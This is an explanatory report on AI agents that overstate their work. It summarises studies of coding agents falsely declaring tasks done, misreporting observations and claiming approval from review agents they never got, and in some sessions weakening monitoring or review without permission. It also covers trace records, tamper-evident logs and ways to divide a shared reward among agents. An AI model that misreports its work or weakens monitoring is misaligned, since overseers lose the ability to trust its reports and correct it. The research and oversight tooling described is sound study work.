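Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, measured how often coding agents oversell their work in real use. The study covers about 8,600 sessions, some from Transluce's own programmers and some from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Zhang used a judge model to look for misleading statements about success, such as declaring an unfinished task done. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or apparently malicious, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to users.

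The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's own. It also found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and none of Transluce's. Across the two behaviours, some agents falsely claimed to have the approval of review agents. This first form of misreported delegation is damaging because a second agent's approval is often the reason a programmer doesn't look at the code. The published rates cover all kinds of work, so they don't show how often agents make this false claim.

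Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, but counted any false or unsupported claim about the agent's work, however small. They drew one report from each of several hundred random sessions and compared it with the records that preceded it. Of the 435 work reports they kept, 162 (37.2 percent) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than two people labelling the reports independently.

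To find out what these claims look like, the researchers also collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. They classified 339 claims from these cases, some of them in more than one category:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | the agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | six pending tasks become fourteen, when the true number is ten |
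| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | the silent audio component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | a health check on the old version serves as proof that the new one works |

Many of these reports described real work. In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Only the delivery was missing, so an overseer who checked just the tests would have found nothing wrong. Resolving a challenged report took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of the agent's time, though the slowest tenth took more than half an hour.

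The taxonomy has no separate category for delegated work, so it gives almost no information on how often orchestrators take credit for their subagents' work. The closest category, information attributed to the wrong source, contains three of the 339 claims. Users usually challenge a report because something is broken, and they have little reason to object when the work is good but the wrong agent takes the credit.

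Software can find many of these claims if it has the records. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra their taxonomy and asking it to check each claim in a report against the earlier trace. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

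Users' complaints add a third kind of evidence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6,623 descriptions of agents handling delegated tasks badly, drawn from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and sorts them into 23 categories. In 10.3 percent of these failures, agents misreported their own actions. One agent reported that it had updated fifteen files, but the user later found that one had not changed. Another 0.6 percent of the failures involved agents delegating without authority, for example by starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too many permissions.

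These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show how common the failures are. Mittal and colleagues tested this by showing 73 experienced users scenarios based on the posts and asking which ones they had experienced. How often participants had experienced a failure had almost no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will tend to miss the most serious false reports, because users who believe a fake review have no reason to post about it.

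### Why the rates differ so much

In OverclaimBench, 80 percent of incomplete reviews were misleading, while severe overselling appeared in fewer than 2 percent of real sessions. A developer could reasonably argue that ordinary use looks much safer, but much of the gap comes from what the researchers chose to count.

The 80 percent applies only to incomplete reviews. As a share of all 1,140 runs, the figure is 55 percent. The 1.8 percent counts only false reports that were flagrant or seriously harmful, and Zhang tuned the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases. When Yang and colleagues counted smaller problems that Zhang's figure excludes, such as misreporting the number of pending tasks, they got 37 percent in sessions from the same collection.

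The remaining difference probably comes more from the tasks. OverclaimBench's tasks require long, repetitive reading, which takes much more work than writing a sentence claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, although they didn't test this. Many real coding requests are shorter, and the program often fails in front of the user if the agent hasn't done what it reported. The models and the judges also differed between the studies.

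Rates also vary within ordinary use. The same judge found severe overselling eighteen times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. A programmer who runs ten sessions a day would meet a severe case about once every six working days at the SWE-chat rate, and about once every hundred at the Transluce rate. The agents and tasks may differ between the two groups, so a company can't safely assume either rate applies to its own staff.

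The low rates are therefore good evidence that most coding sessions don't end in a flagrant or harmful false report. They are much weaker evidence about delegated reviews, where the user sees only the summary and has no failing program to reveal that the report is false. OverclaimBench is closer to that situation but contains only demanding cases.

The accountant's task falls between the two. It involves forty contracts, fewer files than any of the benchmark's scenarios, and simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. But comparing forty scanned pages with forty numbers is the same sort of tedious work, and the bill wouldn't show that a page had been skipped.

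## Records that let an overseer check who did what

A log of the pages the checker opened would show the overseer that its report was false. The overseer would need other records to find out what the orchestrator had asked for and whether the orchestrator could have known that the report was false.

### The record of one delegation

To attribute a failure, an overseer needs six things for every subagent:

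- an identifier for that particular instance, its model version, and the identifier of the agent that started it
- the exact instruction, with everything else in the subagent's context
- its permissions, meaning the files and tools it could use
- every tool call, with its output
- the result it returned
- the parts of that result that entered the final answer

Zhang also publishes a file format for recording a delegated run as a graph of events. Each event is a node, with links to the earlier events it depends on. For the accountant's checker, the graph might contain these events:

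| Event | Agent | Recorded content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Orchestrator | starts checker C-1, with its model version and read-only access to the contracts | 40, the reader's list of rates |
| 42 | Orchestrator | instructs C-1 to compare all forty rates with the page images | 41 |
| 43–52 | C-1 | opens ten page images, one per call | 42 |
| 53 | C-1 | returns the result that all forty rates match | 43–52 |
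| 54 | Orchestrator | sends the accountant the bill and the statement that all forty rates match | 53, and the calculator's total |

Events 43 to 52 show that the result in event 53 is false. The orchestrator received only event 53, so it had no sign of this. Event 42 doesn't mention the poor scans, but the earlier conversation would show that the orchestrator knew about them.

The link between events 53 and 54 is the weakest. Software can record that the checker's result was in the orchestrator's context when the orchestrator wrote the answer, but not that the orchestrator relied on it. Here the wording matches, so it is fairly safe to assume that it did. But if an orchestrator condenses ten reports into one paragraph, an overseer may have to guess which report a sentence came from.

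### How judges do with partial records

Chen and colleagues measured how much a fuller record helps. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent (a single coding agent whose planning and tool modules count as separate components). Who&When shows what each agent wrote but not everything it read. To capture both, they placed a program between the agents and the language model to log every request and reply without changing the agents. They also kept metadata such as each agent's standing prompt, its tools and the system's code.

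They then gave a judge different parts of the record. The judge ran on the older GPT-4o, could look up individual steps, and had the correct answer to each task.

| Record given to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

An overseer needs a record of each agent's inputs because a list of outputs shows only the order of events. If a subagent seems to ignore a warning, a judge can't blame it without knowing whether it received the warning. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When runs, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs. Even with the full trace, the judge missed the faulty step in about 70 percent of cases. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy to only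 33 percent.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a record matter most. They generated 312 runs of a simulated workflow and planted a fault in 216 of them. In each faulty run, one component picked a reference to the wrong item, such as order B instead of order A. Nothing looked wrong until a later component followed the reference and updated order B, and a final check then failed.

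With the full trace, five recent models detected nearly every failure and found its origin in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the trace to general fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. The models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the origin in more than 0.5 percent of cases. They almost always identified the update to order B as the origin, when it was only the visible symptom.

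Deleting only the content of the decision (which reference the component had picked) reduced accuracy at identifying the fault's origin to zero for all five models. This is partly because the benchmark pairs each faulty run with a twin in which a different component makes the same bad choice. Without the decision, the two records are identical, so a judge can do no better than guess between them. Deleting tool inputs and state changes left accuracy at 81 to 100 percent, and four of the models did at least as well as with the full trace. An overseer with limited storage should therefore give priority to keeping the decisions.

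Zhu and Pu also used the twins to test whether judge models admit that they can't tell. The prompt told the models to say so if the evidence didn't identify one origin. When the record was detailed but still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 named a culprit anyway in 12.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before answering lowered the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't change it for the other two. A judge working from a record with a gap can therefore make a confident accusation without giving any sign that something is missing.

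The runs are synthetic, and real failures are harder to diagnose. On 218 TraceElephant runs, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 percent of cases. However, Zhu and Pu had cut long inputs to 3,000 characters, which may have removed useful evidence.

### Standards for recording agents' work

Provenance is a record of where each piece of an output came from and which agent produced or changed it. The usual standard is PROV, which the web standards body W3C published before language-model agents existed. PROV describes entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). It can also record that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one agent acted on behalf of another. In the accountant's case, the list of rates is an entity, the comparison is an activity, and the checker is an agent acting on behalf of the orchestrator.

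*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds the things an AI agent works with, such as prompts, model calls, responses and tools, to the record. The paper demonstrates this on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. If a layer goes wrong, a researcher can trace the problem back through the agent's decision to the prompt and the sensor data. The first implementation's entry for the agent itself contains only an identifier and a name, so an overseer wouldn't learn the agent's version or permissions.

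*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, points out that PROV also has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. This depends on the content of the evidence and the claim, while PROV describes how things came about. A PROV record could show that the checker used ten images to produce its report, but not that ten images don't support a claim about forty.

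OpenTelemetry has a more practical purpose, which is to help engineers see what their software is doing and where it is slow or broken. It records each operation as a span, a timed entry that points to the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it belongs to, the model, the number of tokens and any error. Standing instructions and messages are recorded only if someone turns that on. Without them, the record for the accountant's checker would show that the orchestrator called it and that it finished without an error.

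Zhu and Pu's poor results apply to that kind of record. A developer who turns on logging of message content can get much better results, but this doesn't help when the vendor encrypts the messages, as OpenAI does.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 separates calls to remote agents from calls to local ones. The distinction is useful because a remote agent may belong to another firm, and the overseer's own trace may then stop at the call.

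### Who authorised the work

OpenTelemetry's fields show which software ran, but not who authorised it or under what constraints, as TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues in its newsletter. Researchers have proposed separate records for this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that would let outsiders identify the agent they are dealing with. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends login standards so that a user can give an agent a signed credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do. The accountant's credential could let the system read the contracts but not send the bill.

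Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to narrow at every handoff, so that a subagent gets only what its part of the task requires. A record of those permissions would also help with attribution. If the accountant's reader had no access to the page images, the overseer could see immediately that the reader could not have noticed the bad scan.

Tomašev and colleagues propose signed attestations to let agent A monitor how well agent B supervises agent C. B checks C's work, signs a report on it, and passes that report to A with C's own signed statement. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B responsible, and B has to seek compensation from C.

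Very long delegation chains could still leave nobody clearly accountable, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't make the statement true, and the accountant's checker could have signed its report about forty pages. A firebreak works only if a company takes responsibility for the agent. Signed delegation is most useful when work passes between companies, because inside one firm's system the firm may control every key and is responsible for all the agents anyway.

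### From a claim back to its evidence

A complete trace can still be hard to use, because a reviewer who doubts one sentence may have to search thousands of events for its basis. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that organises the trace around claims. The tool runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's records unchanged. A second AI agent then groups the records into steps and links them. A link can show that a step used a file or produced a result, that a test checked a change, or that a finding supports a claim. The reviewer starts from the claim and follows the links back to the original records.

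In one demonstration, OpenAI's Codex added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. Codex then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard, and wrote another test for it. Codex reported only one passing run in its final message, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. In the accountant's case, a similar graph could link the claim about forty rates to ten images. Someone would still have to notice that thirty were missing, because Kim and colleagues leave the highlighting of unsupported claims for future work.

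The links are also less reliable than the records themselves. LEDGER copies the records mechanically, but the second agent decides what supports what, and Kim and colleagues warn that it can get this wrong or produce unstable results. They therefore keep the original records visible next to the graph. Their two demonstrations show that a reviewer can follow the links but don't measure whether reviewers catch more errors.

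*VeriGraph* (2026) has a data-analysis agent build the graph itself as it works, connecting each final claim to the raw data. The agent may be better than an outside model at identifying which figures it meant to rely on, but this makes the overseer depend partly on the agent's own account.

### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Martin described an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents received 60 statements to prove, along with 47 results from an earlier proof, and finished in 28.7 hours. The lead divided the work, and helpers could ask it about unclear tasks.

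Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a virtual machine with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed its requests to the model, a shared Git repository (which keeps every version of the team's files) and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

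If Anthropic keeps the traffic and the files from such a run, an overseer can answer many questions about it, though some remain open.

| Question | Where to look | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which helper submitted a faulty proof? | its Git branch and its request to merge the work | whether the idea came from another agent's note |
| What was the helper's task? | the instructions in the database | whether the lead divided the problem badly or the helper did poor work |
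| Did the helper finish what it logged as finished? | the repository and Lean's checker | whether it knew that its log entry was false |
| Whose work does the final proof use? | the proof's references to earlier results | how much the failed attempts of other helpers contributed |

The last question usually has no exact answer, because an orchestrator writing prose doesn't have to cite its subagents. A Lean proof has to refer to every result it uses, so software can list them all. Lean also rejects an invalid proof, whatever the helper reports about it. The accountant's bill doesn't have to cite everything it relies on, and no equivalent check rejects it if it's wrong.

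The gateway is especially valuable because it is outside the sandboxes, so a helper can't edit its log. Like Chen and colleagues' logging program, it handles the input and output of every model call. The database is weaker evidence because its entries are the agents' own statements. Even the author's name on a Git commit is text that whoever makes the commit can choose. An overseer should identify an agent by the sandbox a request came from, whatever name the request contains.

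### Records that agents can write or change

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same caution to task status. An agent's own report is enough to mark an attempt as ready for verification, but marking the work as complete requires independently observed evidence. Under that rule, the accountant's system would have treated the check as unfinished until a log showed that forty pages had been opened.

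An agent or a person might also change a record later. *Soei* (2026), a proposed logging system for AI software engineering, guards against this with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Each record's fingerprint $h_i$ covers both the new event $e_i$ and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the two bars mean joining the data together. If someone changes event 53, its stored fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The prototype can verify about 126,000 events per second.

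Someone who controls the whole file could still change event 53 and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To catch this, the overseer needs a copy of the latest fingerprint stored somewhere the agents can't reach. The chain also can't show whether a recorded event was true, so it would preserve the checker's false report.

### Volume and privacy

Anthropic's thousand agents used roughly two billion output tokens, about a third as many as the earlier proof. If that comes to 1.5 billion words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about fifty working years to read them. Overseers of large teams will therefore depend on other models to search the records, and will inherit those models' mistakes about who did what.

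The most useful records are often the most sensitive. A full trace of the accountant's task includes forty supplier contracts and everything the accountant told the system about the client. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using public benchmark tasks, filtering out personal details and inspecting each trace before release. They suggest that others could replace sensitive text with hashes. Soei's ledger stores no content, only fingerprints of the files.

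A fingerprint can prove that the checker received a particular list of rates only if someone kept the list. Judges can't recover the contents from the fingerprint alone, and they do badly without them. A sensible compromise is to keep the content encrypted, limit who can open it, and leave the fingerprints available for routine checks.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a computation was correct without revealing the data. This could work for the calculator's multiplication but would be much less useful for the checker, because no fixed computation defines what counts as looking carefully at a scanned page.

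### What a trace can't explain

The trace shows that the checker opened ten pages, but not why it stopped. It may have lost count or misunderstood the task, or it may have learned in training that such reports usually go unchallenged. Each cause would need a different fix. The checker's written reasoning might help, but Tomašev and colleagues caution that what a model writes about its thinking doesn't always match its internal state.

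Rerunning the checker many times with a clearer instruction could at least show whether the wording affects how often it stops early. The overseer needs the exact model version, the full context and the original files to do this, so a record that is good enough for reading may still lack details the experiment needs.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and let people monitor the system in use. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A firm that relied on Claude Code's saved transcripts for this would have to extend the default retention period of 30 days.

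The duty applies to the system as a whole, and Article 12 doesn't mention subagents. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A provider could therefore argue that one log for the whole system is enough. A regulator could reply that a log is little help in identifying risks if it doesn't show which part failed. The accountant's task probably falls outside the duty, because calculating interest on invoices isn't one of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

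The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so firms should check which date applies.

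## Dividing a shared reward among agents

The accountant's checker may have opened only ten pages because nothing in its training discouraged that. Whether training does so depends on how it divides the reward among agents. The simplest method gives every agent the same team reward, so an agent can receive as much for falsely reporting a check as for doing it.

### Why one reward for the whole team teaches slowly

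In principle, rewarding every agent equally is sound. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, derive the training update for a planner and its workers. Apart from tool outputs, which training can't change, the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of each agent's part, $\tau_i$. The direction of change that raises the average reward $J$ fastest is therefore

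$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_i \nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)\right]$$

The same reward $R$ multiplies every agent's term, so a team reward pushes every agent in the right direction on average. But each push is very noisy, because $R$ also depends on what all the other agents did.

Suppose the team succeeds about half the time, and careful checking raises its success rate by ten percentage points. It takes about 400 runs to tell careful checking from careless checking with reasonable confidence. If careful checking adds only one point, because many other decisions also affect the result, it takes about 40,000 runs. Long traces make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites coding agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. When the whole run gets a single reward, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after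 it.

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose the reader is already good, but the checker is a beginner that raises false alarms. The checker's early attempts lower the team's success rate, so training makes the checker more likely to do nothing. If it does nothing, it never gets the practice it needs to become useful. Researchers call this a lazy agent. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem, free-riding, in which an agent that contributes little still collects the reward when the others do well.

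Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tested a shared reward on a team of agents that answers hard questions by searching the web. They started from a model that had learned to delegate by imitating examples. When they trained the orchestrator and subagents on the shared reward, accuracy fell from 72.5 to 71.0 percent. A judge model rated 21.2 percent of the subagents' reports as helpful, down from 27.1 percent, and 13.8 percent as harmful, up from 12.9 percent. Shared credit may not be the only cause, since accuracy fell further, to 70.4 percent, when they trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged.

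### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Most remedies compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer proposed difference rewards, which pay an agent for what the team would lose without it. If $N$ is the full team and $v(S)$ is the success probability of a group $S$, agent $i$ gets

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Take a team with an orchestrator O, a researcher R and a tester T. O succeeds 20 percent of the time alone, 60 percent with R, 30 percent with T, and 90 percent with both. No group succeeds without O. The difference rewards are:

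- O: 0.9 − 0 = 0.9
- R: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6
- T: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

They add up to 1.8, twice what the team achieves, because a success that requires both O and R counts in full for each of them.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the 0.9 exactly. It imagines the agents joining one at a time, credits each with the improvement it makes on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

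$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | O adds | R adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, R, T | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| O, T, R | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| R, O, T | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| R, T, O | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| T, O, R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| T, R, O | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.517** | **0.267** | **0.117** |

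Difference rewards suit training because the amount subtracted from an agent's reward doesn't depend on the agent's own behaviour, so if R raises the team's success rate by one point, its difference reward also rises by one point. The Shapley value suits dividing a fixed sum, such as a payment or a computing budget, because its shares add up to the whole.

Training agents on their Shapley values can reward changes that hurt the team. Suppose R starts testing its own work. O and R now succeed 90 percent of the time without T, but R's longer reports confuse T, and the full team's success rate drops from 90 to 85 percent. R has made the team worse, yet its Shapley value rises from 0.267 to 0.300, while its difference reward falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar flaw when they used the Shapley value to assign blame.

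Difference rewards work poorly when agents duplicate each other's work. If two testers would each catch every bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. Neither then has a reason to keep testing while the other does. The Shapley value would split the credit between them, but calculating it exactly requires considering every possible group of agents. Three agents form eight possible groups, ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion.

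### COMA, VDN and QMIX

Foerster and colleagues' COMA (2018) compares an agent's action with the agent's own usual behaviour instead of its absence. It trains a critic, a model that predicts the team's expected reward $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ in situation $s$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

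The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which holds the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed and averages over everything agent $i$ might have done, weighted by how often it does each. Suppose T tests thoroughly half the time and skims the other half, and the critic predicts a success rate of 0.9 for thorough testing and 0.6 for skimming. The baseline is 0.75, so thorough testing gets +0.15 and skimming gets −0.15. T gets the +0.15 even if this run later fails for some other reason.

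COMA needs a list of possible actions, which is easy to supply for a video game. A language model's action is an entire message, and Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that a program can sample alternative messages but can't list them all. COMA also needs an accurate critic. When Chen, Sun and colleagues trained one to rank alternative messages, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.29 with rankings based on continuing the run sixteen times from each message.

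Value decomposition trains the agents on a team value built out of individual ones. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the team's value is a plain sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i$$

Each agent can then choose the action with the highest $Q_i$, and the combined choice is also best for the team. The sum is a strong assumption. In the worked example, adding R improves the success rate by 0.4 without T and by 0.6 with T, and no single number for R fits both. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function and requires only that the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises:

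$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

That is enough to represent the example, because adding R always helps. But it can't handle cases where an agent's best choice depends on what another agent does at the same moment. For example, if R and T must use the same file format, the better format for each agent depends on which one the other chooses.

### What it means for a language model to be absent

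Removing one player from a simulated game is fairly simple. When an orchestrator expects a report from R, however, R's absence could mean an empty reply, a notice that no researcher is available, or a report from a cheaper model. R's difference reward depends on which one is used. In the worked example, O and T might succeed 30 percent of the time when O receives an empty report. If O knows from the start that it has no researcher, it may look things up itself, and they might succeed 50 percent of the time. The same work by R would then earn a difference reward of 0.6 under the first definition and 0.4 under the second.

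*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) includes two runs in which a researcher hides a subagent's reply and lets the orchestrator answer again. The orchestrator had to say what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. The subagent found that it was 92 percent. With the reply hidden, the orchestrator noted in its reasoning that the response was masked and guessed 85 percent, so the subagent clearly deserved credit.

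The second question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The subagent reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that no formal parties existed at the time, and the orchestrator said so. Without seeing that reply, the orchestrator answered "Democratic-Republican", a party founded years later. The paper presents this subagent as harmful, which by its definition means the run scored better without the subagent. The answer key must therefore have favoured the wrong answer. A credit method can't correct a bad reward, so here it would have penalised the subagent for a correct reply.

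Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that deleting a message can also bias the credit, because it changes what later agents read, and that extra runs won't remove this bias. The bias is the same for every message an agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best. But it differs from one decision to another, so comparing two agents' credit is unreliable.

### Adapting group comparisons to teams

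MATPO, the method from Mo and colleagues, keeps the shared reward. It uses a single language model as both the planner and the workers, with a different prompt for each role, which saves memory because the trainer runs only one model. Every worker gets the planner's advantage unchanged. On three search benchmarks, MATPO scored 18.38 percent higher, in relative terms, than single-agent training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* later reported averages on four benchmarks of 30.8 points for MATPO and 27.9 for a trained single agent. Both results support using a team, but they don't show that a shared reward is the best way to train one.

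M-GRPO, from Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trains separate models for the main agent and the subagents and gives them separate rewards. A subagent's reward is

$$R_{\text{sub}} = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\, r_{\text{team}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{judge}}$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted report, $r_{\text{team}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right, and $r_{\text{judge}}$ is another model's rating of the subagent's own work. A badly formatted report gets nothing at all. In the accountant's failed run, the reader would get 0.6 if the judge recognised its copying as faithful. In a run where the bill happened to be right, the lazy checker would get 0.5 if the judge noticed the unopened pages, and 1.0 if it didn't.

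M-GRPO then compares subagents only with other subagents on the same question. The orchestrator may call a subagent twice in one run and ten times in another, so the method duplicates or drops subagent transcripts at random until each run has eight. Training used two clusters of 32 processors, twice as many processors as the single-agent baseline, and running the judge takes additional compute. Training both models worked better than training only the orchestrator, which worked better than using a single agent. Hong and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They call the balance between the two weights, 0.4 and 0.5, crucial because too much weight on the team's result brings back the noise, while too much on the judge's score lets subagents score well without helping the team. Their experiments test other design choices but not these weights.

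Dr. MAS, from Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, changes only the scale of the reward. Ordinary GRPO applies one group average and one standard deviation to every agent. Dr. MAS calculates them separately for each agent $k$, over the steps where that agent was active:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This matters when agents work at different times. Suppose a team attempts a question ten times and succeeds nine times, so the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The orchestrator calls the search agent only twice, once in a success and once in the failure. Under ordinary GRPO, the search agent's advantages are +0.33 and −3. Under Dr. MAS, they are +1 and −1. Feng and colleagues prove that the typical squared size of an agent's update grows with

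$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which is about 4.6 for this search agent and exactly 1 once it has its own baseline. Large updates make training unstable.

Dr. MAS needs no extra runs and computes only a few more averages. Feng and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary GRPO of 5.6 percent in mathematics and 15.2 percent in search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 points. Most of the search gain comes from one of the four setups, in which the team of agents trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling its search agent and scored 28.0. The team trained with Dr. MAS scored 43.8 in that setup, just above the 42.1 of a trained single agent. In the other three setups, Dr. MAS improved scores by between 1 and 2.5 points.

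Avoiding such a collapse is valuable, but Dr. MAS still can't distinguish useful work from idleness. If the checker opens ten pages in one successful run and forty in another, it gets the same advantage in both. Feng and colleagues say that credit assignment between agents remains unsolved.

### Hiding one subagent at a time

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, tries to separate the agents' contributions. For each subagent, it hides that subagent's work, lets the rest of the team produce an answer, and subtracts the new result from the original. The difference is the subagent's credit. SHARP adds this credit to the team's reward, weighting the two equally, and adds a small bonus for valid tool calls. The orchestrator's bonus depends on how much credit its subagents earn.

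SHARP's credit is a difference reward, because it only ever removes one agent from the full team. The paper calls the credit Shapley-based, but a true Shapley value would average an agent's contribution over every group of agents. In the worked example, SHARP would estimate 0.6 for R, not 0.267. A difference reward is arguably the better choice for training, but SHARP's credits don't add up to the team's reward.

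On the four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6 points, compared with 30.8 for MATPO. Its largest gain was on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, where accuracy rose from 47.0 to 50.8 percent. The test had only 200 questions, so that gain amounts to about eight more correct answers. Crediting only the planner gave 47.6 percent and crediting only the workers gave 48.0, so most of the improvement appeared when both received credit.

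The extra answers nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. The share of subagent calls that improved the outcome rose from 11.0 to 13.0 percent, and the share that harmed it fell from 5.5 to 4.4 percent. More than four in five calls therefore received zero credit. Some were probably wasted, but others may have helped without changing whether the final answer was right, and an all-or-nothing reward doesn't measure that kind of help.

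Li and colleagues' CCPO also removes one agent at a time, from a team where one agent thinks and another solves. It often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied with the model and dataset.

### Replaying the run from one message

C3, the method from Chen, Sun and colleagues, replaces a message instead of deleting it. This avoids the problem of defining absence, because later agents always read a message that the same agent could really have sent. The method has four steps:

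1. It stops a recorded run just before an agent sends a message.
2. It samples several alternative messages from that agent.
3. It continues the run from each alternative several times and records the average final reward, $\hat{Q}_j$.
4. It subtracts the average reward of the other alternatives from $\hat{Q}_j$ to get the advantage of message $j$.

Suppose the accountant's orchestrator samples two instructions for the reader, and only one warns that the scans are poor. The team succeeds in three of four continuations with the warning and in one of four without it. The instruction with the warning gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and the other gets −0.5. Unlike Dr. MAS, C3 can reward one sentence in an instruction without rewarding everything else in the run.

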